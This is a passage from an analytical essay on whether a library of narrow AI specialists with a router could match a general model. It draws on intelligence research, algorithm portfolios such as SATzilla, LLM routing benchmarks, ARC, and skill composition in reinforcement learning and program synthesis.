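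People can also learn from an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned by trial and error which arbitrary symbols went together in each of two contexts. As they learned, cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, came to encode the context. When the experimenters told a person the rule instead, the same organisation appeared in that person's brain within minutes. A fixed library can't learn this way, because nothing in it changes when someone explains a new task.

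Kilov accepts that some transfer between fields is genuine, such as the use of the inverse square law, but he suggests that such successes are rare and that scientists who have several may just be lucky. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen or more heads by chance. The correct figure is about 207, so lucky streaks are more common than he thought. But luck in finding an idea doesn't explain why the idea then works in several fields, or how thousands of physics students learn to use it in all of them. Luck also wasn't the only factor in the large study of scientific careers that he cites, by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues. A scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers, but scientists differed in a stable factor that affected the impact of all their work.

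Kilov's conclusion therefore holds best on the coverage reading of "general". A library with enough narrow systems could do most of what people do, and it would be odd to call it stupid. On the learning reading, his argument supports only a library that can make new narrow systems, and he doesn't explain what would make them.

### Why do scores on different mental tests go together?

People with larger vocabularies also tend to be better at solving puzzles with shapes, which suggests that human abilities are not entirely separate. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all mental tests. In a varied set of tests, a single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores.

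Spearman thought that *g* reflected one underlying cause, a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. In its simplest form, his model of a person's score on test *i* is:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i \qquad\qquad r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Here *g* is the person's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *e* is everything specific to that test. If scores are standardised, the correlation *r* between two tests is the product of their λ values. If a vocabulary test has a λ of 0.8 and a shape puzzle has a λ of 0.7, their scores will correlate at 0.56.

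The same correlations can arise without any general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed this in 2006 with a model in which separate abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves their reasoning, and better reasoning helps them to guess the meanings of new words. In the model, each ability eventually settles at the level:

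$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

*K* is the level the ability would reach alone, which depends on genes and surroundings, and *M* is how much another ability contributes to it. Suppose there are two abilities, their *K* values are independent and vary equally, and each *M* is 0.3. Their correlation is then 2 × 0.3 divided by 1 + 0.3², or about 0.55. That is almost the same as in the example with a common cause, although the two abilities started out independent.

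There is some direct evidence for this kind of growth. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation in 2016. They argue that every test uses many mental processes and that these overlap between tests, especially the ones that control attention and hold information in mind. If two tests each depend equally on four independent processes and share two of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Kovacs and Conway add that the shared processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track halfway through a problem will fail it however good their spatial skills are.

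The last two theories are somewhat encouraging for a library's designer, because neither needs a single general faculty. But neither treats abilities as isolated from one another. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities correlate only because each helps the others grow. A finished chess engine and a finished translation program don't help each other grow, so *M* between them is zero. In Kovacs and Conway's theory, abilities share working parts, so improving one part helps with many tasks.

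However, correlations between test scores can't show how a mind is built, because they measure differences between people. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines, although brakes and engines are separate parts. The same caution applies to AI models, whose scores on different benchmarks also tend to be correlated.

### Modules in the mind

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of input and can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system doesn't use the measurement.

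Fodor thought that reasoning was different and couldn't consist of modules, since a module works by ignoring most information. A juror deciding whether to believe a witness might need to consider a train timetable, the weather or an old quarrel, and nobody can list in advance which facts will matter. New beliefs also have to fit with everything else the juror believes. Analogy was one of Fodor's main examples of such reasoning, because it brings in knowledge from a subject that had seemed irrelevant.

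Peter Carruthers, also a philosopher, argued in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) that modules make up nearly all of the mind, including reasoning. He used a looser definition, in which a module is a distinct part with its own job that can change or fail without the rest doing so. He argued that evolution improves complex organisms one piece at a time, which works only if the pieces are fairly independent. He also thought that no mind could search everything it knows before each decision, so its parts must work with limited information.

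Carruthers then had to explain how modules produce flexible thought. He proposed that the mind broadcasts some results to many modules at once, as in global workspace theory, and that people use inner speech to combine ideas from different modules and try them out. He drew on experiments by Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke on how people reorient themselves.

Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, then turned toddlers around until they were disoriented. The toddlers used the shape of the room to search for the toy but ignored the coloured wall, while adults used both. In a later experiment, adults who had to repeat a stream of speech as they searched behaved much like the toddlers, as if they needed language to combine the two clues. Other researchers have weakened the evidence that language is needed by showing that young children use the coloured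 wall in a larger room, and that fish can use a coloured wall too.

Even if Carruthers is right, his modules differ from the components of a fixed library because some of them exist to learn, such as the system with which a child acquires a language. A mind could consist entirely of specialised parts and still learn new tasks if some of those parts specialise in learning. A growing library could copy that arrangement.

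If Fodor is right, the human mind looks more like a library run by a general model, with specialised senses passing information to a reasoning system that has no fixed speciality. That wouldn't prove that machines need the same design, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without playing as people do. But in any large library, the most useful component may belong to a subject that seems unrelated to the task, a problem that Fodor described and that Gick and Holyoak's students ran into.

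## How would the system pick the right component?

A fixed library faces that problem on every task. Its router has to choose one component before any of them has started work, and no later step corrects a bad choice. The computer scientist John Rice gave the problem its standard form in 1976 and called it the algorithm selection problem. It has four ingredients:

- x is the problem to solve.
- f(x) is a list of features, meaning facts about the problem that a program can measure cheaply, such as its size.
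- A is one of the available algorithms.
- p(A, x) is how well algorithm A does on problem x, for instance how quickly it finishes.

The aim is to find a rule S that takes the features and returns an algorithm:

$$A = S(f(x)), \quad \text{with } S \text{ making } p(A, x) \text{ as large as possible}$$

In a library, S is the router. Finding p(A, x) for every algorithm would mean running them all, so the router has to predict performance from the problem's features. *Algorithm Selection for Search*, a survey of the field, reports a 2003 proof by Guo that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case of it. That rules out a perfect universal router, but a useful one only has to be right most of the time on the problems people actually have.

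### A portfolio that won competitions

SATzilla, a program from the University of British Columbia, solves satisfiability (SAT) problems by choosing among solvers that other people wrote. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. For example, "A or B, but not both" is true when A is true and B is false. Engineers use much larger formulas to check hardware designs and plan schedules. No solver is best for all of them, and one that does well on some problems can be dramatically slower than the alternatives on others.

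Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *SATzilla*:

1. The team runs every solver on a large set of training problems and records how long each takes.
2. For each solver, it fits a model that predicts the logarithm of the running time from a problem's features.
3. Given a new problem, SATzilla first runs two solvers briefly, in case the problem is easy.
4. If neither succeeds, it measures the features, predicts each solver's time and runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that one crashes, it runs the next best.

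Some of the features come from trial runs. SATzilla runs three search methods for about a second each and uses the results to classify the problem. Measuring features can be slow. On some industrial problems, measuring them all would have taken 20 minutes, so the team stopped measuring after 60 seconds and used a default solver instead.

*SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version that chooses by voting. For every pair of solvers, a model predicts which will do better on the problem. Each prediction counts as a vote, and the system runs the solver with the most votes. Training penalises a wrong vote in proportion to the time it would lose, so confusing two equally fast solvers hardly matters.

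SATzilla took two second places and a third in the 2003 SAT Competition, then three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in 2007. On randomly generated problems, the 2007 version was more than three times as fast on average as its best component. It won gold in all three main categories in 2009. SAT Challenge 2012's *Results* give the share of 600 problems that each program solved in each category:

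| Type of problem | SATzilla | Best single solver entered | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 88.5% | 79.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard combinatorial | 79.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |
| Random | 53.5% | 70.5% | 93.0% |

The oracle is an imaginary perfect chooser that gets credit for every problem at least one entrant solved. SATzilla closed 60% of the gap between the best single solver and the oracle on application problems, and 67% on hard combinatorial problems.

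On random problems, SATzilla lost badly to a solver called CCASat, probably because CCASat was not in its library. SATzilla's 31 components were solvers that were already public when the team built it. The year before, the team had let SATzilla choose from the competition's own solvers. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) report in *SATzilla Results from the Data Analysis Track of the 2011 SAT Competition* that in this test it closed 90% of the gap between the winner and the oracle on random problems, 53% on crafted problems and 28% on application problems.

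The 2011 test also measured each component's contribution by removing it and counting the problems that SATzilla could no longer solve. On application problems, removing any one solver lowered the share solved by at most 1.6 percentage points, because others could replace it. On crafted problems, removing a solver called Sol lowered it by 8.1 points. A component's value to a library therefore depends on what the others can't do, and a mediocre solver with an unusual strength may be more useful than a second excellent one. Xu and colleagues note that dropping a solver can even improve the portfolio, because the router can no longer choose it by mistake.

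A portfolio also depends on other people continuing to write solvers. The team stayed out of the main contest in 2011 to avoid discouraging solver developers. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* now allow pure portfolios of different groups' solvers in only one track.

### Coverage and routing

SATzilla's components all do the same job. A library meant to be general would contain components for very different jobs, and its score would depend on four quantities:

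- c, coverage, is the share of tasks for which the library has a suitable component.
- r is the router's accuracy on those tasks.
- a is a specialist's score on its own tasks.
- b is a specialist's score on tasks that are not its own.

$$\text{score} = c\,[\,ra + (1-r)\,b\,] + (1-c)\,b$$

The part in square brackets is the score on covered tasks, where the router usually finds the right specialist. The last part is the score on uncovered tasks, which go to the wrong specialist whatever the router does. If specialists score 0.98 on their own tasks and 0.10 on others, the results are:

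| Share of tasks covered | Router right 95% of the time | Router always right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

At 60% coverage, perfecting the router adds less than three points, while filling the gaps in the library adds 33. Coverage matters more here only because it has further to rise. The formula simplifies to b + cr(a − b), in which coverage (c) and routing accuracy (r) appear only as a product. A library that covered 95% of tasks but had a router that was right 60% of the time would gain more from perfecting the router than from filling its gaps.

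A library is growing usefully only if the product of its coverage and routing accuracy rises. If coverage rises from 60% to 90% while routing accuracy falls from 95% to 63%, the product stays at about 57% and the library has gained nothing.

### The case against a single model

Liao and colleagues argue that a router with specialists isn't just workable but far better than one model trained on everything. Their argument, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, begins with the compromise that a single model has to make. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. If different tasks need different parameters, the single model has to settle somewhere between them:

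$$L_{\text{single}} \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k L_k(\theta_k^*) + \sum_{k} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, \lVert \theta_{\text{single}} - \theta_k^* \rVert_{H_k}^2$$

Here α is the share of the work in task k, L is the loss on that task and θ* is the parameters that suit the task best. H measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*. The first sum is the loss a team of specialists would have, and the second is the single model's penalty.

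Suppose a model has one parameter, whose best value is 0 for one task and 1 for another. If the tasks are equally common and H is 1 for both, the best compromise is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.125. If one task had a larger H, the compromise would move towards that task's best value.

This penalty is a problem for a small model, but the comparison gives every specialist as many parameters as the single model, so ten specialists have ten times as many in total. A larger single model could store a separate parameter for each task and let the input determine which one to use, much as mixture-of-experts networks activate only some of their parts for each input.

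Liao and colleagues then assume that models are large enough to fit all their training data, which also undermines this step of their argument. A single model that perfectly fits the training data for every task involves no compromise on any of them, at least on that data.

### How much data would each need?

Liao and colleagues claim a much larger advantage in data. They treat each input as a point in a space with D dimensions, one for each of the numbers that describe it. The inputs for any one task vary in only d ways, where d is far smaller than D. For example, a photograph of a face contains millions of numbers, but much of the difference between two face photographs comes from who is in them and how the light falls.

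A learner that relies on similar past examples needs some that are close to each new case. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line, but the same spacing takes 100 points on a square and 10 to the power 20 in a space with twenty dimensions. Liao and colleagues therefore give the following rates, where N is the total number of training examples and K is the number of specialists sharing them:

$$\text{error}_{\text{single}} \propto N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad \text{error}_{\text{specialist}} \propto \left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

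With a million examples, D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, and ignoring constants, the single model's error is 0.50 and each specialist's is 0.056. Liao and colleagues add the specialists' errors together, which gives 0.56, slightly worse than the single model. They then simplify the formula by dropping the division of the data among specialists, which lowers the total to 0.32.

Adding the errors is a mistake that weakens their own argument. Each task goes to one specialist, so the system's expected error is the average over tasks, which is still 0.056.

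The more serious problem is the rate at which Liao and colleagues say a single model learns. They justify this rate by saying that, without assumptions about structure, a single model has to learn the whole D-dimensional space. But by their own account, the real inputs occupy only K thin regions of that space, each with about d dimensions, and a single model trains on those same inputs. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answers to the most similar past examples, learns at a rate that depends on the data's own dimension near each point. Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved a similar result for deep neural networks in 2020.

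In the example, a nearest-neighbour learner could pool all one million cases without knowing that there were ten tasks. If the tasks' inputs were well separated, the closest examples to a new case would nearly always come from the same task as that case. About 100,000 examples would belong to that task, so the error would again be about 0.056, without a router. If two tasks had identical inputs but needed different answers, both the single learner and a router that saw only the input would fail.

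These results remove the reason for assuming that a large network must have the worse rate, though they don't prove that every large network reaches the better one in practice. Liao and colleagues also use the dimension of the task in their own formula for Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, but they replace it with D for the single model.

### What if the tasks have something in common?

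The main calculation also assumes that the tasks share no useful structure. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues relax this with a number γ, the share of each task's structure that is common to all of them. The data that specialists need, relative to a single model, then becomes:

$$\frac{N_{\text{specialists}}}{N_{\text{single}}} \propto K^{d}\, \varepsilon^{(1-\gamma)(D-d)}$$

Here ε is the target error. They conclude that specialists keep an exponential advantage at any γ below 1, but this holds only when ε is small enough. With the same K, D and d and ε = 0.1, the two approaches need equal amounts of data at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.9, the specialists need about 250 times as much.

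The formula also leaves out the main benefit of sharing: a single model can learn the common part from all the examples. If that part has dimension 4, a million pooled examples give an error of 0.032. Ten separate specialists with 100,000 examples each get 0.056, and they would need ten million in total to match the shared model. Ngo raised this kind of waste as an objection to Drexler's separate services, arguing that most of them would need the same understanding of language.

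The mathematics therefore supports only the conclusion that small specialists with a good router can match a single large model when tasks have little in common. Training the specialists separately wastes more data as their tasks share more.

### Does the best number of specialists lie in the middle?

So far the calculation has ignored the router's mistakes. Liao and colleagues estimate their effect by multiplying the router's error rate by the damage each mistake does. For a neural-network router trained on M examples, their bound on the error rate grows as the square root of K/M. Ten times as many specialists would raise the bound about threefold, unless the router also had ten times as many examples. For a router made of decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple tests, the bound grows only with the logarithm of K. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real router may do much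 better.

Each routing mistake also does more harm in a larger library, because its specialists are narrower and so less useful outside their own tasks. In their model, sending a task to the wrong specialist causes about two-thirds of the maximum possible loss with ten specialists and nine-tenths with a hundred.

They conclude that total error follows a U-shape, because a small set of specialists is too general and a large set is hard to route between. Their formula doesn't produce this shape, although the explanation sounds reasonable. The term they label as decreasing with K is K times a constant, divided by N to the power 1/d, which increases with K if d stays fixed. Averaging the errors doesn't help, because dividing the data among more specialists still makes each one worse. Both parts of the total rise with K, so the best number of specialists under this formula is one.

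The U-shape appears only if narrower jobs are also simpler, so that d falls as K grows. The table gives the average error with a million examples and a perfect router. The dimensions in the last column are invented.

| Specialists | Error if d stays at 4 | Error if d falls as jobs narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 (d = 20) |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 (d = 4) |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 (d = 3) |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 (d = 3) |

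In the last column, splitting the work helps until the jobs stop getting simpler. After that, it only leaves less data for each job. Splitting translation into French and Japanese might make each job easier, but splitting French translation by day of the week would not. The best number of jobs therefore depends on the tasks, and can't be worked out from this theory.

### Routers among language models

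Most current routing research studies how to choose among language models. This is an unusual kind of library because the models are general, so the wrong one often gives a good answer. In the coverage formula, b is close to a. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, raising routing accuracy from 50% to 95% improves the score on covered tasks by less than five points. With the narrow specialists in the earlier example, the same improvement would add about 40 points.

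Different models still fail on different questions, so a perfect router would do much better than any one model. Real routers have achieved little of that gain. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 sets of questions. The best methods performed almost equally well, and several recent ones, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model. Routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. When at most three of 20 small models were right, two of the leading methods picked a correct model only about a quarter of the time.

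Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 21 methods in *The Routing Plateau*. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five, while the best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Even a nearest-neighbour method, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, ranked in the top two on all five benchmarks.

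They say this is because most routers learn which models are strong overall and keep choosing those, even on questions that only a weaker model gets right. Two good routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions and still get nearly equal scores, because each did better than the other on about the same number of those questions. When Lu and colleagues gave eight routers more than ten times as much training data, a larger text encoder and full retraining, accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points but remained 13 points below the oracle.

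The oracle may be an unfair standard, however. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the oracle selects models using the correct answers, while a router has only the question. Suppose eight models guess at random on a multiple-choice test with four options. At least one of them will be right on about 90% of the questions, so the oracle will score about 90%, but no router can score more than 25% on average.

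Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the best model scored 60.7%. An oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one scored 91.3%, but the best router beat the best model by only 2.3 points. Lucky guesses could explain part of the oracle's lead on MMLU, but they are a poor explanation for its lead on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without answer options. There, the oracle beat the best model by 20 points and the best router beat it by 1.5. Across the four benchmarks, the best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap between the best model and the oracle.

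In 2012, SATzilla recovered much more of its gap on application and hard combinatorial problems, though not on random ones. The two measurements are not strictly comparable. One difference is that SATzilla tries a problem briefly before choosing, while most of these routers choose from the question's text alone. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest giving language-model routers part of a model's attempt before they choose, which would make routing slower and more expensive.

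The most encouraging result for a library of specialists comes from a very simple router. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The questions covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best model got 245 questions right, and at least one other model was right on each of another 29.

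Choosing one model in advance for each type of task alone gained 21 of those 29. Choosing by language as well gained two more, which left only six that a better router could add. The lookup table Lee adopted got 262 questions right at a cost of $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

Lee chose the table's entries and scored the table using the same 294 questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The test was also small, and about 5% of the individual results changed between two identical runs. But the finding fits Li and colleagues' observation that the best routers do about as well as a rule that picks one model for each set of questions. Recognising the type of task seems to be the easy part of routing, and it matters most for a library of narrow systems, because a chess engine and a translator differ far more than two language models do.

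However, a lookup table has no row for a type of task that nobody anticipated. The routers in these studies must always choose one of the available models, and every question comes from a benchmark that at least some models can handle. The studies therefore don't test whether a router can recognise that nothing in the library fits. If a library covered 60% of tasks, its router would have to do this for the other 40%.

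## Can components together do what none can do alone?

A chain of components might do a task that no single component can. If a library has 100 components and each can use any component's output, they can form 100 to the power 5, or 10 billion, chains of five. The main attraction of a composable library is that it offers far more possible combinations than the number of systems its builders have to build.

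Most of those combinations do nothing useful, so the system has to search for the ones that do. If it tested 1,000 chains a second, it would need 116 days to try every chain of five and about 3 billion years to try every chain of ten. The search is easier if many components are incompatible. If each output suits only ten of the 100 components, only a million chains of five remain, and testing them takes 17 minutes. A guide that suggests a few likely next steps helps even more, but it has to be right at every step. If its suggestions include the right component 90% of the time, it will lead the search to a particular five-step chain only 59% of the time.

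The right chain can still fail when the system runs it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step chain succeeds 77% of the time and a 20-step chain 36%. For a 20-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Catching errors at each step makes the chain much more reliable. Suppose a checker notices 90% of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and lets the system try each failed step it notices once more. Each step then succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the 20-step chain succeeds 86% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because a component that fails on an input will often fail on it again. Checking is also much easier for some tasks than for others. Anyone can see whether a list is in order, but it may take a second translator to notice a mistranslation.

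### Searching for chains in the ARC contest

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), released in 2019, became a well-known test of this kind of search. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the private test tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one.

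The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program solved about 20% of the 100 private tasks. Its author had written a set of simple grid operations by hand, and the program searched combinations of them until one fitted the examples. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%.

Together, the entries solved far more than the winner did, with 49 private tasks each solved by at least one team. All of those teams used some form of brute-force search, but they succeeded on different tasks. Like the oracle scores for routers, however, the 49% assumes a perfect way of picking the right answer.

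Choosing among candidate programs is easier in ARC than in most settings, because a system can run each one on the example pairs and reject those that fail. But two programs can both fit the examples and produce different outputs for the new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that an actual combination of the two best programs from the contest scored about 31%. That is about 11 points better than the winner alone but well below 49%, though it combined only two entries.

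Chollet and colleagues saw the 49% mainly as a fault in the test. They concluded that brute force could solve too many of the tasks, so solving them was weak evidence of progress towards AGI, and they began work on a new version. The result still supports composable libraries, because the programs solved tasks that their developers had never seen, which a fixed library could not have done. But the developers could study 800 public tasks of the same kind before choosing their operations, so people supplied much of the necessary knowledge.

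Pooling helped again in 2024, when the solvers differed more. Some entries searched for a program, while others used a neural network to predict the answer grid directly. The best entries of each kind scored around 40%, but the two kinds tended to solve different tasks. The winning team combined both methods and scored 53.5%.

Raising scores through search alone took a lot of computation. Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write thousands of programs for each task and scored 43% on a similar set of tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% this way would take about 100 million programs per task.

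### Combining skills with a guarantee

In a chain, each component finishes before the next one starts. A system can combine some skills more closely by choosing anew which one to follow at each decision. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, provides a guarantee for one way of doing this.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that take place in the same world and differ only in what they reward. They describe each step the agent takes by a list of features, such as how many apples and pears it picks. A task is then a list of weights that gives the value of each feature:

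$$r = \phi \cdot w \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

- φ is the features of one step, w is the weights, and r is the reward for that step.
- π is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation.
- ψ, the successor features, is the total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows π. Later steps count for slightly less.
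- Q is the total reward that the agent can expect from doing so.

The successor features record what a policy collects, whatever that is worth. When the weights change, the agent can work out the new value of every stored policy by multiplication, without trying any of them again. It then chooses its action as follows:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \, \max_{i} \, Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

For each possible action, the agent calculates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then following whichever stored policy is best from there. It takes the action with the highest total, then repeats the calculation in the next situation. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement.

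Suppose a robot at the gate of an orchard has two stored skills, one for collecting apples and one for collecting pears. The left path passes four apples and then forks, with three more apples to the north and five pears to the south. The right path leads to six pears. The apple skill goes left and then north, while the pear skill goes right. A new task pays one point for each fruit of either kind. If later fruit counts as much as earlier fruit, the robot's options at the gate are:

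| First move | Skill followed afterwards | Apples | Pears | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Apples | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Left | Pears | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Right | Either | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot goes left from the gate, although the pear skill would have sent it right. At the fork it compares three apples with five pears and goes south. It earns nine points without any further learning, while the apple skill alone would have earned seven and the pear skill six.

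The combined policy is always at least as good as each stored one:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_{i} \, Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This holds because the robot always has a stored skill that would collect the total it expects. When it goes left, it expects nine points because the pear skill could collect them from there. At the next decision it can continue with that skill, and it does something else only if it expects at least as many points that way. Switching therefore never lowers the expected total. If the world involves chance, the same reasoning applies to averages.

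The guarantee weakens when the estimates are wrong. If each estimate of Q can be off by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse than the best stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 40ε when γ = 0.95, where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before.

Barreto and colleagues also give a limit on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit depends on how close the new task's weights are to those of a task the agent has already solved. They suggest building a library of skills spread across all the weights that might occur. This is practical when there are only a few weights, but covering ten weights at ten levels each would take 10 billion skills.

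In one of their experiments, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three kinds of object, whose values changed 250 times. It earned more than twice as much on average as an agent using an earlier method of reusing old policies. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which an agent learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food. It could then immediately seek coffee while avoiding food, though it had never practised avoiding anything. An ordinary agent trained only on this new task eventually did better, but it needed much more experience.

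The method doesn't help when a task depends on something the features leave out. Suppose the next task in the orchard rewards only mushrooms. The features count only apples and pears, which now earn no reward, so every row of the table comes to zero. The robot has no reason to prefer either path, so its two skills don't help with the task.

Partial overlap can still help. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are possible even when the features can't express the new reward exactly. For example, if mushrooms mostly grew under the pear trees, the pear skill would be a good start.

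The agent may also miss a good plan even when the features are complete. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a commuter who would do best to visit one café and then another on the way to work. The method won't find that route unless a stored policy already connects the two cafés.

All the stored skills must also share the same world, actions and features. That is reasonable for the skills of one robot, but a chess engine and a translation program share none of these, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a library of unrelated systems.

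### Sixteen tasks from two

In other tasks, the agent has to reach an acceptable goal. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how to combine such tasks with "and", "or" and "not". The paper's simplest world has four rooms with a goal in each. The agent learns two base tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room.

It can then solve "top and left", which means the top-left room, or "top or left, but not both", which means the top-right or bottom-left room. "Neither top nor left" means the bottom-right room. Each of the four rooms can be acceptable or not, so there are 16 (2⁴) possible tasks, and the two base tasks can express them all. Three base tasks can distinguish eight goals and express 256 tasks, and four can express 65,536.

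To make this work, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent learn the value of heading for every goal, including those the current task doesn't reward. An ordinary agent learning to reach a top room only needs to know about the nearest one. To combine two base tasks with "or", their agent takes the higher of the two tasks' values for each goal, and for "and", it takes the lower.

The result is less surprising given that the agent knows how to reach all four rooms by the time it has learned its two base tasks. The 16 tasks differ only in which rooms are acceptable, so none requires a new ability. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that most of the base tasks are unnecessary when actions have predictable results. The agent only needs to learn one task in which every goal counts and one in which none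 does, however many goals there are.

Policies are much harder to combine exactly when chance affects the outcomes of actions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that in some unpredictable worlds, every possible set of acceptable goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets. For instance, a slippery corridor might be a good choice if the rooms at both ends are acceptable, but a bad one if only one is. In a simulated building with 16 goals, the combined policies performed close to the best possible when the agent rarely slipped, but fell further behind as slips became more common.

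### Libraries that write their own components

A growing library can store its solutions to easy tasks and use them as components for harder ones. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) present in *DreamCoder*, does this with short computer programs. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds them to the library as new operations.
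3. It trains a neural network, on past solutions and on problems it makes up, to predict which operations a new task will need.

In one test, DreamCoder worked on 109 tasks involving lists of numbers and built a library of around 20 operations. One of these finds the *n*th largest number in a list and is built from operations DreamCoder had learned earlier. Using it, DreamCoder found a program that sorts a list with five calls to the library, in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues calculate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

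The difficulty of searching for a program is roughly the number of plausible operations at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With ten operations, a program of 32 calls is one of 10^32 possibilities. If adding 20 operations shortens the program to five calls, the number of possibilities falls to 30^5, or about 24 million.

A bigger library also slows the search for programs that don't need the new components. A five-call program that needs only the original ten operations was one of 100,000 possibilities and is now one of 24 million. A new component is therefore worth storing only if it shortens enough programs to make up for slowing the search for others. DreamCoder's neural network reduces this slowdown by ruling out unlikely operations.

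*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses a general model, GPT-4, to build a library of programs for playing the open-ended game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes tasks and writes programs to carry them out. If a program fails, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback from the game. Once a separate GPT-4 checker judges the task complete, the agent stores the program with a description. For each new task, it retrieves the five stored programs that seem most relevant. In 160 rounds of prompting, the agent obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods.

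Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, another agent running on GPT-4. Each agent tried each task three times.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts | Average rounds to make a compass |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | None succeeded |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 |
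| Voyager without its library | 11 | 26 |
| Voyager with its library | 12 | 18 |

AutoGPT's improvement is a little evidence against Yudkowsky's doubt that AI systems could share what they learn, since AutoGPT used skills that Voyager had acquired. But Voyager itself succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so the stored skills mainly saved it time. They may matter more for longer projects, since in a separate test Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with its library and in none without it.

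Agents built in 2026 do more to test and manage the skills they store. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent with a built-in skill for creating other skills. The agent tests each new skill before reusing it, and can repair or rewrite those that fail. This matters in a growing library because a faulty skill can spoil every later chain that uses it.

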